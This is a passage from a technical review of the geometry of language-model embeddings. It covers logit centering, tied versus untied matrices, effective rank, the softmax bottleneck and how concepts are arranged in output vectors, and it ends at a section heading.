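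They scored each method by its learning-rate sensitivity. For each learning rate, they took the final loss, capped at the loss before training, and subtracted the lowest loss across all learning rates. The score is the average of these differences, so a low score means a badly chosen learning rate does little harm. The table shows the results for untied embeddings.

| Parameters | Baseline | Weight decay | z-loss | Soft-capping | μ-loss | μ-centering |
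|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29M | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57M | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109M | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221M | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

Stollenwerk and colleagues rank μ-centering, μ-loss and soft-capping roughly equal at the top, followed by z-loss, weight decay and the baseline. They warn against giving small differences much weight, because divergence depends partly on chance. The ranking was the same with tied embeddings. The two new methods, μ-centering and μ-loss, each added less than 1% to the training time.

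z-loss does not hold the average logit at zero. Its penalty vanishes whenever Z = 1, for example when all 50,304 logits equal −10.8, and it does not stop individual logits from becoming extremely negative. It is also harder to tune. In the largest model, μ-loss scored 0.055 or 0.056 for any λ from 0.0001 to 100. The best setting of z-loss scored 0.101, and λ = 100 ruined training.

In exact arithmetic, subtracting the average changes no predictions or gradients, so its benefit must come from reducing rounding errors. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested this by varying the numerical precision of the output layer in a model with 28 million parameters. Training failed earliest when the layer used bfloat16 throughout, and later with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, training stayed stable in all five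 runs, even though the logits grew too. At mixed precision, μ-centering, z-loss and training the output matrix with SGD each prevented the failure.

Subtracting the average does not always prevent divergence. In models with 404 million parameters, Chen and colleagues combined it with a retuned Adam, and training still diverged at the highest learning rate, whereas training with SGD on the output matrix remained stable. They caution that their findings may not fully apply to larger models at ordinary learning rates.

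### Computing the overlaps before and after

Computing the mean overlap and the mean squared overlap before and after subtracting the average row shows how much of a measured overlap comes from the shared direction. Both computations should treat unused tokens and the gain of the final normalisation layer the same way.

The average vector contributes to the cosines between token vectors, but it does not change the softmax output because it adds the same amount to every logit. In GPT-2 small, if the vectors are equally long, a hidden state that points along one token's vector gives the other tokens an average of about 27% of that token's logit. This causes less interference than the percentage suggests, because a boost that all the other tokens receive equally does not change their probabilities relative to one another.

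If all output vectors have length 1 and the same component along the shared direction, the two measurements have a simple relationship. Writing a² for the mean overlap before the subtraction,

overlap before = a² + (1 − a²) × overlap after

As a rough estimate from Luisto's figures, the subtraction should raise the standard deviation of the overlaps in GPT-2 small from 0.054 to about 0.054/(1 − 0.27) = 0.074. The mean squared overlap would fall from 58 times the random value 1/m to about 4 times. In GPT-2 Medium it would fall from 100 times to about 5 times. Real rows differ in length and in how far they lean, so only a direct measurement can confirm these numbers. If they are roughly right, the shared direction accounts for more than 90% of the mean squared overlap in both models, but the rest is still several times the random value.

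If subtracting the average vector lowers the mean squared overlap to about 1/m, that indicates the excess came from the shared direction and is not a sign of confusion between tokens. If the overlap stays well above 1/m, some token vectors still point the same way relative to the average. These tokens may be related words or unused tokens, or the vectors may barely use some dimensions.

The mean overlap can also stay positive after the subtraction, because subtracting the average makes the vectors sum to zero, while overlap depends only on their directions. For example, nine vectors of length 1 pointing left and one of length 9 pointing right have an average of zero but a mean overlap of 0.6. Something similar can happen if many rare tokens have short vectors on one side and a few frequent tokens have long ones on the other. Unlike a common shift, this arrangement affects predictions, because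 it lets the model raise or lower the logits of all the rare tokens relative to the frequent ones.

The shared direction varies so much in size between models that comparisons without this test can mislead. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the token embeddings of six recent large models and found gpt-oss-120b about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. This may be why Guha's threshold for that model was so high even though its embeddings are untied. Unlike Liu and colleagues, *Kronecker Embeddings* subtracts the average before computing cosines.

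## How tied matrices and training settings change the geometry

Width is rarely the only difference between two language models. Tied embeddings are more common in smaller models, as *Kronecker Embeddings* points out, so a plot of overlap against width may also compare tied models with untied ones. Batch size, weight decay and the amount of training text can differ too, and each can change the overlaps.

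### Which role shapes a tied matrix

To see which of its two roles shapes a tied matrix more, Lopardo and colleagues compared three tied models with similar untied ones:

- OLMo-1B, which its developers released in a tied version in February 2024 and an untied one in July 2024, trained on different versions of the same dataset
- GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied), both trained on a dataset called the Pile
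- Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied)

Two separately trained models use unrelated coordinate systems, so a token's vectors in the two models have a cosine near zero even if both models arrange their tokens alike. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a matrix R to bring the rows of one embedding matrix as close as possible to the rows of the other, then averaged the cosine between each token's two vectors. In one version, R could only rotate or reflect the vectors, which preserves the overlaps between vectors in the same matrix. In another, R could be any linear map.

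| Matrices compared | Rotation or reflection | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B: untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo-1B: untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo tied | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo tied | 0.376 | 0.507 |

In both model pairs, Qwen3 and GPT-Neo/Pythia, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. The Qwen3 models have different widths, so Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbours. The tied matrix shared 71% of these neighbours with the output matrix and 37% with the input matrix. The resemblance to the output matrix is weaker for GPT-Neo and Pythia, where the same test gave 41% and 37%.

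Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the size of the gradients early in training. They trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients that reached the shared matrix from the input side and the output side. In the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total gradient norm came from the output side.

They then tested this explanation by multiplying the input-side gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to an untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to an untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from a single run of each version. If the output side originally contributed 70% of the gradient and the input side 30%, multiplying the input side by five would have raised its share to about two thirds. The matrix was still much more similar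 to the output matrix, so gradient size cannot be the whole explanation.

When the matrices are separate, output vectors also move further than input vectors. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found that by the end of training, the output matrix of Pythia-160M had moved 3.2 times as far from its random starting point as the input matrix had. When the vocabulary is split into tenths by frequency, the ratio is about three in each, so the gap is not limited to rare tokens, whose input vectors change only when the token appears in the text.

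### Two findings about tying that seem to conflict

Guha found that tied matrices usually have much larger overlaps than untied ones, but in experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, tying made the overlaps smaller. The table shows their results for models that differ only in whether the embeddings are tied. It gives effective rank, explained below, as a percentage of its maximum.

| Width | Embeddings | Mean overlap | Effective rank | Loss |
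|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | tied | 0.87 | 56% | 6.78 |
| 64 | untied | 0.91 | 49% | 6.68 |
| 384 | tied | 0.69 | 81% | 5.00 |
| 384 | untied | 0.79 | 74% | 4.97 |
| 768 | tied | 0.56 | 88% | 4.59 |
| 768 | untied | 0.66 | 85% | 4.62 |

Both findings can be true because Guha measured the input matrices of untied models, while Kulkarni and colleagues measured the output matrices. Together, the findings suggest that untied input vectors overlap least, untied output vectors overlap most, and tied vectors fall in between.

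This order fits what happens during training. Input vectors start out nearly orthogonal and change little early in training. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps, the average cosine between a vector and its starting position was 0.87 for input vectors and 0.56 for output vectors. Output vectors also receive the updates that push them in a shared direction. A tied matrix receives both the input and output updates.

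However, slow movement cannot fully explain the small overlaps between input vectors, because by the end of training the input vectors of Pythia-1B had an average cosine of only 0.32 with their starting positions. The order also needs a direct test, because it combines results from very different models. Most of Guha's models are far wider than the ones Kulkarni and colleagues trained.

The effect of tying could be mistaken for an effect of width. At width 768, tying lowers the square of the mean overlap, which is a lower bound on the mean squared overlap, by 28%. Doubling the width of the untied model from 384 to 768 lowers this bound by 30%.

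Qwen2.5, one of the four families that Liu and colleagues measured, ties its embeddings only in its smaller models. If tying lowers overlaps there too, it affects only the narrower models, so the measured overlap falls less steeply with width than it would if all the models had untied embeddings. GPT-2 ties its embeddings at every size and Pythia at none, so neither has this problem.

### What effective rank measures

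Kulkarni and colleagues mainly studied the effective rank of the output matrix. Let σ₁ to σₘ be its singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each of m perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum to get shares:

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σₘ)

effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − … − pₘ log pₘ)

The result is 1 if only one singular value is non-zero and m if all are equal. For example, two equal singular values give 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.75. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the result by the width to compare models of different sizes.

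A shared direction lowers effective rank much less than it lowers the participation ratio. Suppose 50,304 vectors of equal length in 768 dimensions have a mean overlap of 0.66 because of a shared direction, and are otherwise spread evenly. Their effective rank is about 676, or 88% of the maximum, but their participation ratio is only 2.3. The gap arises because the participation ratio depends on squared length, 66% of which lies along the shared direction, while effective rank depends on the singular values, and the shared direction accounts for only 5% of their sum.

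*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) similarly points out that stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, can stay near one even when many other directions are active. In the example above, the stable rank is 1.5.

The untied model of width 768 has an effective rank of 85% and a mean overlap of 0.66. Its mean squared overlap is more than 330 times the random value 1/m. Effective rank mainly describes how the vectors spread outside the shared direction, so it can be high even when the overlaps are large.

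A high effective rank is also not evidence of learning, because a random matrix of this size starts at about 99.8% of the maximum. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that an output matrix can keep a high rank while its contents resemble an untrained model's.

### How 108 small models responded to their training settings

Kulkarni and colleagues trained models of six sizes, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and widths from 64 to 768. Every model had six layers, untied embeddings and the same vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and was trained on the Pile with AdamW. By default, they used 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 sequences, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that ended at 1% of its peak. For each size, they varied one setting at a time, except that they raised the batch size along with the number of tokens.

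| Setting | Range | Effect on effective rank | Effect on mean overlap | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | 32 to 512 sequences | rises | falls | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.01 to 0.5 | rises | falls | depends on model size |
| Higher final learning rate | 0% to 10% of peak | higher at 10% | falls | rises |
| More tokens, with larger batches | 8 to 128 billion | rises | falls | falls |

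Changing the peak learning rate had little effect on the effective rank, which fell slightly in small models and rose slightly in larger ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches and repeatedly push many output vectors in the same direction, while larger batches average out some of this effect. But batch size also changes the number of training steps. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 122,000 steps at a batch size of 32 and only 7,600 at 512. The model trained with larger batches therefore gets far fewer updates to move it away from its random initialization, where the effective rank is nearly at its maximum.

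The runs with more tokens help separate the two explanations. Training on 128 billion tokens with batches of 512 takes about 122,000 steps, the same as the default, but the effective rank is still higher. Fewer steps therefore cannot be the only reason for the higher rank. However, this comparison changes both the batch size and the number of tokens, so it cannot show what more tokens would do at a fixed batch size.

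Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the shared direction grew during training, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues found that the mean overlap fell with more tokens. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Kulkarni and colleagues reached 128 billion tokens by using larger batches rather than more steps.

Stronger weight decay raises the effective rank of the output matrix but tends to lower the rank of other matrices. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar effect across a network's weight matrices. The second paper explains that weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values, so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking small singular values that do little to lower the loss.

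Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that, in the output matrix, weight decay mainly counteracts the uneven updates that different tokens receive and stops a few directions from growing without limit. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, stronger weight decay leads to weak superposition. A result about weight decay in one kind of matrix or model therefore does not carry over to another.

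Training settings matter less in the larger models, where the effective rank barely changes with batch size. Changing the activation function, moving the normalisation layers or switching from the Pile to another web dataset changed the mean overlap by at most 0.04, less than tying the matrices did.

### Effective rank and loss

Models with a higher effective rank tend to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70 across the 108 models. But larger models have both a higher effective rank and a lower loss, and training settings also affect both. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for model size and all the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. Adding effective rank to a prediction of loss from model size, compute and number of tokens did not improve the prediction.

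The correlation was almost unchanged, at −0.72, after an adjustment that compared each model's loss with the loss a standard scaling law predicts from its size and number of tokens. This adjustment does not account for batch size or weight decay, so it cannot separate their effects from that of effective rank.

Individual models depart widely from the trend. Some models with a high effective rank did badly because they had trained on few tokens in very large batches. The two smallest model sizes did best with weak weight decay, which lowers the effective rank.

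A low effective rank can still reduce performance once a model is quantised, meaning that its weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Some of the smallest models performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but became much worse after quantisation.

### The rank limit of the softmax

There is a theoretical reason to expect a low rank to hurt. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, restate a result that Yang and colleagues proved in 2018. Let the rows of H be the hidden states for many different contexts. The logits for all of these contexts form the matrix

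L = HWᵀ

which has rank at most m, the width of the model. To turn logits into log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number from each row of L, which can raise the rank by at most 1. The model's log-probabilities therefore have rank at most m + 1. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, the model cannot match them in every context, however good its hidden states are. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

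Despite the limit, Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give each context's most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. If the output vectors lie at different points on a circle of radius 1 and h points in the direction of token i's vector, token i has the highest logit. As h gets longer, starting from zero, the token's probability rises continuously from 1/n towards 1, where n is the number of tokens. The most likely token always has a probability of at least 1/n, so some length of h gives the correct probability to the desired precision.

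Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the question to several of the most likely tokens at once.

These results show what is possible in principle, but training may not be able to achieve it. If GPT-2's 50,257 output vectors were evenly spaced on a unit circle, the hidden state h would need a length of about 300 million to make one token ten times as likely as its neighbours. The final normalisation layer would normally keep h much shorter than that.

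Low rank also slows learning. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is Wᵀ(p − y), where p − y lists the prediction errors for all tokens. Multiplying by Wᵀ compresses n errors into m numbers, and Godey and Artzi found that this removes 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm. This percentage alone does not measure the harm, because part of the lost gradient corresponds to logit changes that no change in the hidden state could produce.

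Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained eight models with the same 1.8-billion-parameter body and a width of 4,096, but limited the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. Models with higher ranks learned faster. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion. Raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still helped.

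### Why some small Pythia models get worse late in training

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses the rank limit to explain why the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters starts to rise again late in training. On one test of predicting a passage's last word, Pythia-160M's perplexity was 24.6 at its best checkpoint and 32.9 at the end of training.

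At about the same time, the singular values of the smaller models' output matrices became more and more equal, and then one abruptly grew much larger than the rest. Larger models did not show this pattern. *Tending Towards Stability*, by Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, also studied this decline in the Pythia models.

Godey and colleagues tested how much rank a model needs by freezing several trained models and giving them new output matrices of limited rank. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Pythia-160M has a width of 768, so the rank of its output matrix is always below that threshold.

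The threshold applies to new output matrices on top of frozen models. When Godey and Artzi later trained the whole model together with its output matrix, rank still mattered well above 1,000.

Kulkarni and colleagues questioned whether the collapse of the output matrix causes the decline. They compared three models with 14 million parameters:

| Model | Training | Does the effective rank collapse? | Does the loss rise late in training? |
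|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | original recipe | yes, abruptly | yes |
| OLMo-14M | matched to Pythia-14M | no | no |
| OLMo-14M | 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 | yes, gradually | no |

The one architectural difference between the matched OLMo model and Pythia is that OLMo runs its attention and feed-forward layers one after the other instead of in parallel. The OLMo model did not decline, so a small width does not make the decline inevitable. Godey and colleagues had stressed that they could study only the Pythia models and that their results did not show that all small models must decline.

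Kulkarni and colleagues conclude from the third model that a low effective rank alone does not cause the decline. But this model was trained on only 8 billion tokens, whereas the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion and declined late. The third model might have declined with more training, and its collapse was much more gradual. The experiment shows that a model can have a low effective rank without declining over a short run, but it does not rule out that an abrupt collapse harms a model over a long one.

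They also conclude that the decline does not require a low effective rank. These three models don't support that conclusion, because the only one that declined had also collapsed. Supporting it would require a model that declines while its effective rank stays high.

The evidence fits a common cause of the collapse and the decline at least as well as it fits the collapse causing the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect Pythia's parallel attention, and they found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's output matrix was much higher than in their own models. To settle the question, researchers would need to prevent the collapse in a Pythia model without changing anything else and see whether the model still declines.

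Whatever its cause, the collapse can distort the relationship between overlap and width, because a dominant singular value raises the mean squared overlap. In Pythia, this happens in the narrowest models, so overlap appears to fall faster with width. This could affect the trend that Liu and colleagues measured, since Pythia was one of their four model families.

### What must match before comparing two models

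To attribute a difference in overlap to width, one should first check these five things:

| What to match | Why it matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tying | Tied output vectors overlapped less than untied ones in otherwise identical models. | Compare output matrices only, and keep tied and untied models apart. |
| Vocabulary | Tokenizers differ in how many rare and unused tokens they contain. | Use models with the same tokenizer, or only the tokens they share. |
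| Batch size | Larger batches go with smaller overlaps, especially in narrow models. | Compare the number of training steps as well. |
| Weight decay | Stronger weight decay goes with smaller overlaps. | Find out whether it applied to the embeddings, since some recipes exempt them. |
| Tokens seen | Overlaps change during training, and some small models collapse late. | Compare checkpoints after equal numbers of tokens, and look for a sudden jump in the largest singular value. |

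The optimiser and the final learning rate should match too, because both can change the mean overlap.

Among public model families, Pythia comes close to meeting these conditions. All its models have untied embeddings and were trained on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, so researchers can measure the overlaps before and after the small models collapse. If overlap falls with width at the earlier checkpoints, the late collapse cannot be the only reason for the trend.

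## Telling meaningful overlap from interference

Two output vectors may have a large overlap because their tokens are likely in similar contexts, rather than because the model has too few dimensions to separate them. For example, "cats" and "dogs" are both plausible after "I like" and both implausible after "The square root of", so similar output vectors let the model raise or lower their logits together. The mean squared overlap includes both this useful similarity and interference, so part of a high value may reflect what the tokens have in common.

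### When overlap improves predictions

In a softmax, the log odds between tokens i and j depend only on the difference between their vectors:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Suppose h has length √m, as it does after RMS normalisation, and is equally likely to point in any direction. The log odds then have a standard deviation of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ across contexts, which equals L√(2(1 − ρ)) for two vectors of length L with overlap ρ.

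If both vectors have length L = 2 and are at right angles, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 2.8, so the odds typically shift by a factor of about 17 between contexts. If the odds between "cats" and "dogs" in real text typically shift by a factor of only 2.7, the vectors need an overlap (cosine similarity) of 0.88 to match. The formula does not include the width m, so adding dimensions would not make a smaller overlap fit better. Real hidden states are less evenly spread, which changes the numbers, but two tokens whose relative odds stay nearly constant still need similar vectors.

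Prieto and colleagues found a related benefit in autoencoders. When they compressed the data to just 200 dimensions, the feature directions formed clusters that matched semantic categories. If interference were purely harmful, an autoencoder would reconstruct a feature best when it was active alone. In realistic data, they found both helpful and harmful interference in the same model, even for the same feature.

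The comparison with output vectors is inexact because several features can be active at once, but only one token comes next. For output vectors, whether two tokens can replace each other matters more than whether they appear side by side.

### The upper tail of the overlaps

The simplest way to look for meaningful overlap is to list each token's nearest neighbours, the tokens whose vectors overlap most with its own. Guha did this for input vectors. In many models the distribution of overlaps had a longer tail on the right than on the left, and the tail contained recognisable pairs:

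- Spelling variants and inflections, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", account for much of the tail. They form clusters around certain tokens, each of which is typically the nearest neighbour of ten or more others.
- Related words such as "cat" and "dog" overlap less. Guha suggests that both lean towards a common "animal" direction instead of directly towards each other, but calls this speculative.

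Guha used "quick" and "un" as an unrelated pair for comparison. Guha also computed "king" − "man" + "woman", a classic test of whether directions carry meaning. Once tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women" were excluded, "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not the nearest.

The same neighbour lists are easy to make for output vectors after subtracting the average row from each one. The lists show that two tokens are related, but not how. Ma and Wolfinger examined the neighbours of "Dogs" in Phi-2 and found that they could not separate broader terms from narrower ones by distance alone. They also needed a second number for each token, its bias plus a quarter of its vector's squared length.

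A small overlap is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated. In simulations for *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, concept vectors tended to end up nearly at right angles when there were enough dimensions, whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

Obviously related pairs of tokens contribute little to the mean squared overlap. If every token in the smallest GPT-2 had ten neighbours with an overlap of 0.5, these pairs would add about 10 × 0.25/50,257 = 0.00005, or 4% of the value for random vectors. If every token instead had an overlap of 0.1 with 1,000 loosely related tokens, those pairs would add 0.0002, or 15%. Most of the meaningful overlap in this average may therefore come from broad categories of tokens, whose individual overlaps are small.

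### A parent concept plus a difference

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represented each broad category as a vector and asked how the vector for "animal" relates to those for "mammal" and "bird". Ideally, moving the hidden state along the animal vector makes all animal tokens more likely without changing the odds between a mammal and a bird. The output vectors of all animal tokens must then have the same inner product with the animal vector, and those of all other tokens must have an inner product of zero with it. From this they proved that a child concept's vector equals its parent's vector plus a difference at right angles to the parent's vector.

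For example, the vectors animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0) and bird = (1, 0, 1) fit this description. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the animal vector. Under this arrangement, related concepts overlap no matter how many dimensions the model has.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, each with a 2,048-dimensional vector. They used concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, keeping the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They subtracted the average output vector from each vector and whitened the result, as for the causal inner product. Each concept's vector then points in the direction along which its words' vectors have a high average and little spread. Results for LLaMA-3 8B were largely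 similar.

The first test estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words. The held-out words' output vectors had nearly the predicted inner product with the concept vector, while those of random words averaged close to zero. Shuffling the output vectors among the tokens reduced the held-out words' inner products to about zero as well.

They then added the difference between two parent concepts to the hidden state and computed the change in log odds between tokens of the two parents and between tokens of two child concepts. The table gives means and standard deviations over pairs of tokens.

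| Direction added | Change between the parents | Child concepts | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The child concepts barely move on average, as predicted, but a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically change by a factor of about three.

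The third test measured the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. It was close to zero, as the theory predicts, but meaningless vectors can produce the same result. Suppose all token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent has N words, its vector has squared length 1/N. If the child's words are all among the parent's, the inner product of the two concept vectors is also 1/N. The inner product of the parent's vector with the difference is therefore 1/N − 1/N = 0, so the cosine is zero too.

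Park and colleagues saw this in their control, where the cosine stayed near zero after shuffling. They therefore repeated the test using a separately chosen 70% of each concept's words, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. They describe a value of −0.2 as far from trivial in so many dimensions, and the calculation above gives about −0.19 for the shuffled vectors in this test if the parent has three times as many words as the child. The real vectors therefore differ from meaningless ones, probably because different words from the same category share a component.

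Their other baseline, a randomly chosen parent, is less informative. It gave cosines far from zero, but any unrelated concept would, because subtracting a vector leaves a difference that points partly away from it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives the formula for two vectors of equal length with overlap ρ:

cosine = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is −0.71 for vectors at right angles. The same paper applied the estimator to the activations of R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B on texts about mathematical structures. The cosines were −0.67 to −0.68 across 120 pairs that each matched a concept with a broader one, against −0.70 for random pairs. These activations do not show the pattern found in Gemma's output vectors.

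*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* ran the original code on two other sets of concepts, emotions and five nonsense categories. Each nonsense category had about 100 unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Among the emotions, "joy" and "sadness" were nearly at right angles, although they are opposites. Both sets gave plots like those for animals, and so did a random, untrained output matrix. These results undermine right angles as evidence of a learned hierarchy. They do not explain the result for held-out words, since the words left out of a nonsense category should have nothing in common with the rest.

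### What word co-occurrence can explain

Nava and Wyart accept that the pattern exists but propose a simpler cause. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and this may be enough to arrange their vectors in a hierarchy. They measured co-occurrence with

Mᵢⱼ = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

where R is how often words i and j occur together, divided by how often they would if they were independent. M is 0 at chance level, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance, and −2 for words that never do.

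They counted words up to 16 positions apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Their word set contained 11,735 WordNet nouns that were also single tokens in Gemma, each assigned to one meaning. On average, M fell with the number of steps d between two words in the hierarchy, roughly as

M = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d)

If M depends only on d, its eigenvectors follow the hierarchy. For example, organism might have the children plant and animal, with flower and tree under plant, and bird and fish under animal. The fitted formula then gives a largest eigenvalue of 3.5, for a direction in which all seven words have the same sign. The next largest is 2.7, for a direction that separates plants from animals. The next two are both 1.8, for directions that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. In vectors built from M, broad distinctions therefore account for more variance than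 fine ones.

To test this, Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors directly from the co-occurrence counts, with 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma 2B. They also centred and whitened Gemma's output vectors over the whole vocabulary. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of 21 root words and measured how closely the leading eigenvectors of each set of vectors matched those predicted from tree distance. For both kinds of vector, the match was closer than when they shuffled the vectors across the vocabulary or only within each tree. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

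They then repeated the parent-and-child test that Park and colleagues had used, again with 70% of the words. For both Gemma and artificial vectors, the cosines were close to zero for true parents and far from zero for random ones. The artificial vectors varied more, and their cosines were not exactly zero even though the vectors contained no noise.

This shows that the near-right angles do not require a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. However, the artificial vectors came from the fitted formula, which takes WordNet distances as input, so the hierarchy was already in them. The test therefore shows that similarity falling with tree distance is enough to produce the pattern, but not that raw co-occurrence counts produce it. The evidence from actual counts is the match between eigenvectors.

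The reply also doesn't change the fact that adding the plant-to-animal direction shifts the log odds towards animals, whatever caused the vectors to lie that way. Nor does it establish how Gemma acquired its geometry, because the theory covers word2vec, and Nava and Wyart leave transformer training to future work. Their word set covers less than 5% of Gemma's vocabulary and ignores capital letters, so it cannot account for overlaps such as the one between "cat" and "Cat".

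### Separating the parts of a measured overlap

A measured mean squared overlap mixes the shared direction, crowding and shared meaning. Three comparisons can separate them in part.

**Subtracting the average row** shows how much of the overlap comes from the shared direction. It does not show how much of the remaining overlap comes from crowding and how much from meaning.

**Compare with random vectors that have the same covariance.** These vectors use each dimension as much as the real ones do but have no relationships between particular tokens. To make them:

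1. Centre the rows, scale them to length 1 and rotate them onto their principal axes.
2. Shuffle each coordinate among the tokens, separately from the other coordinates.
3. Scale the new rows to length 1 and compute their overlaps.

The two sets will have almost the same mean squared overlap, whatever the tokens mean. Let C be the average of uuᵀ over the n scaled rows u. Independent random vectors with this C have a mean squared overlap of trace(C²), and the real rows have

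trace(C²) − (1 − trace(C²))/(n − 1)

For the smallest GPT-2, the difference is at most 0.00002, so the useful comparison is between the upper tails, such as each token's largest overlap. The bundles of identical vectors described earlier have the same C as evenly spread random vectors, but their largest overlaps are 1 instead of about 0.15.

Giving the random vectors the same covariance as the real ones can change which pairs look meaningful. By the rough estimate given earlier, subtracting the average should leave the overlaps in GPT-2 small with a standard deviation of about 0.074. If the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, a token's largest overlap would be about 0.31 by chance. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore stand out against evenly spread random vectors but not against ones with matched covariance.

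This comparison can miss broad categories. If plants and animals lie at opposite ends of an axis, their separation adds to the covariance, so the random vectors also vary more along that axis. The comparison detects only relationships beyond this shared variance, so it cannot show whether a heavily used dimension reflects crowding or meaning.

One way to compare overlap with co-occurrence is to compute M for a large sample of token pairs, using the model's own tokenizer, then group the pairs by M and average the overlaps in each group. If overlap rises with M, some of it follows the statistics of text. For output vectors, it is better to also compare the contexts that come before each token, because tokens that often occur together are not always interchangeable. "New" and "York" often occur together but can rarely replace each other, while "Monday" and "Tuesday" often can.

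Overlap that neither measure predicts may be interference, but it may also reflect spelling, grammar or noisy counts for rare tokens. Predictable overlap can also be harmful. "Monday" and "Tuesday" share many contexts, so their vectors should overlap, but the model has to distinguish them after "The day after Monday is".

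## Judging whether the vectors are in superposition

Two output vectors can overlap because their tokens have related uses, so overlaps alone are not enough to tell whether a model is in superposition. Liu and colleagues instead base their conclusion that language models are in strong superposition on a toy model and the lengths of the output vectors.

### A model that compresses and restores features

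The toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues changed it slightly. It compresses a list of n feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore the list. In each example x, feature i is active with probability pᵢ. If it is active, xᵢ is a random number between 0 and 2, and otherwise xᵢ is 0. The model computes

h = Wᵀx,  y = ReLU(Wh + b)

and training minimises the squared error ‖y − x‖², averaged over examples. W has one row per feature, and each row has two jobs: it writes the feature into h and later reads it back. If a row has length zero, its feature leaves no trace in h, and the best the model can do is always output that feature's average.

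The model can use the biases in b to remove interference. Suppose two features have rows of length 1 with an overlap of 0.1, and only the first is active, with value 1. Without biases, the outputs are 1 and 0.1. If both rows grow to a squared length of 1.11 and both biases are −0.11, the outputs are 1 and 0. A bias is the same for every example, so it must be large enough to cancel the worst interference that its feature usually receives. Liu and colleagues therefore expect training to reduce the largest overlap more than the sum of the squared overlaps.

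### What row lengths show in the toy model

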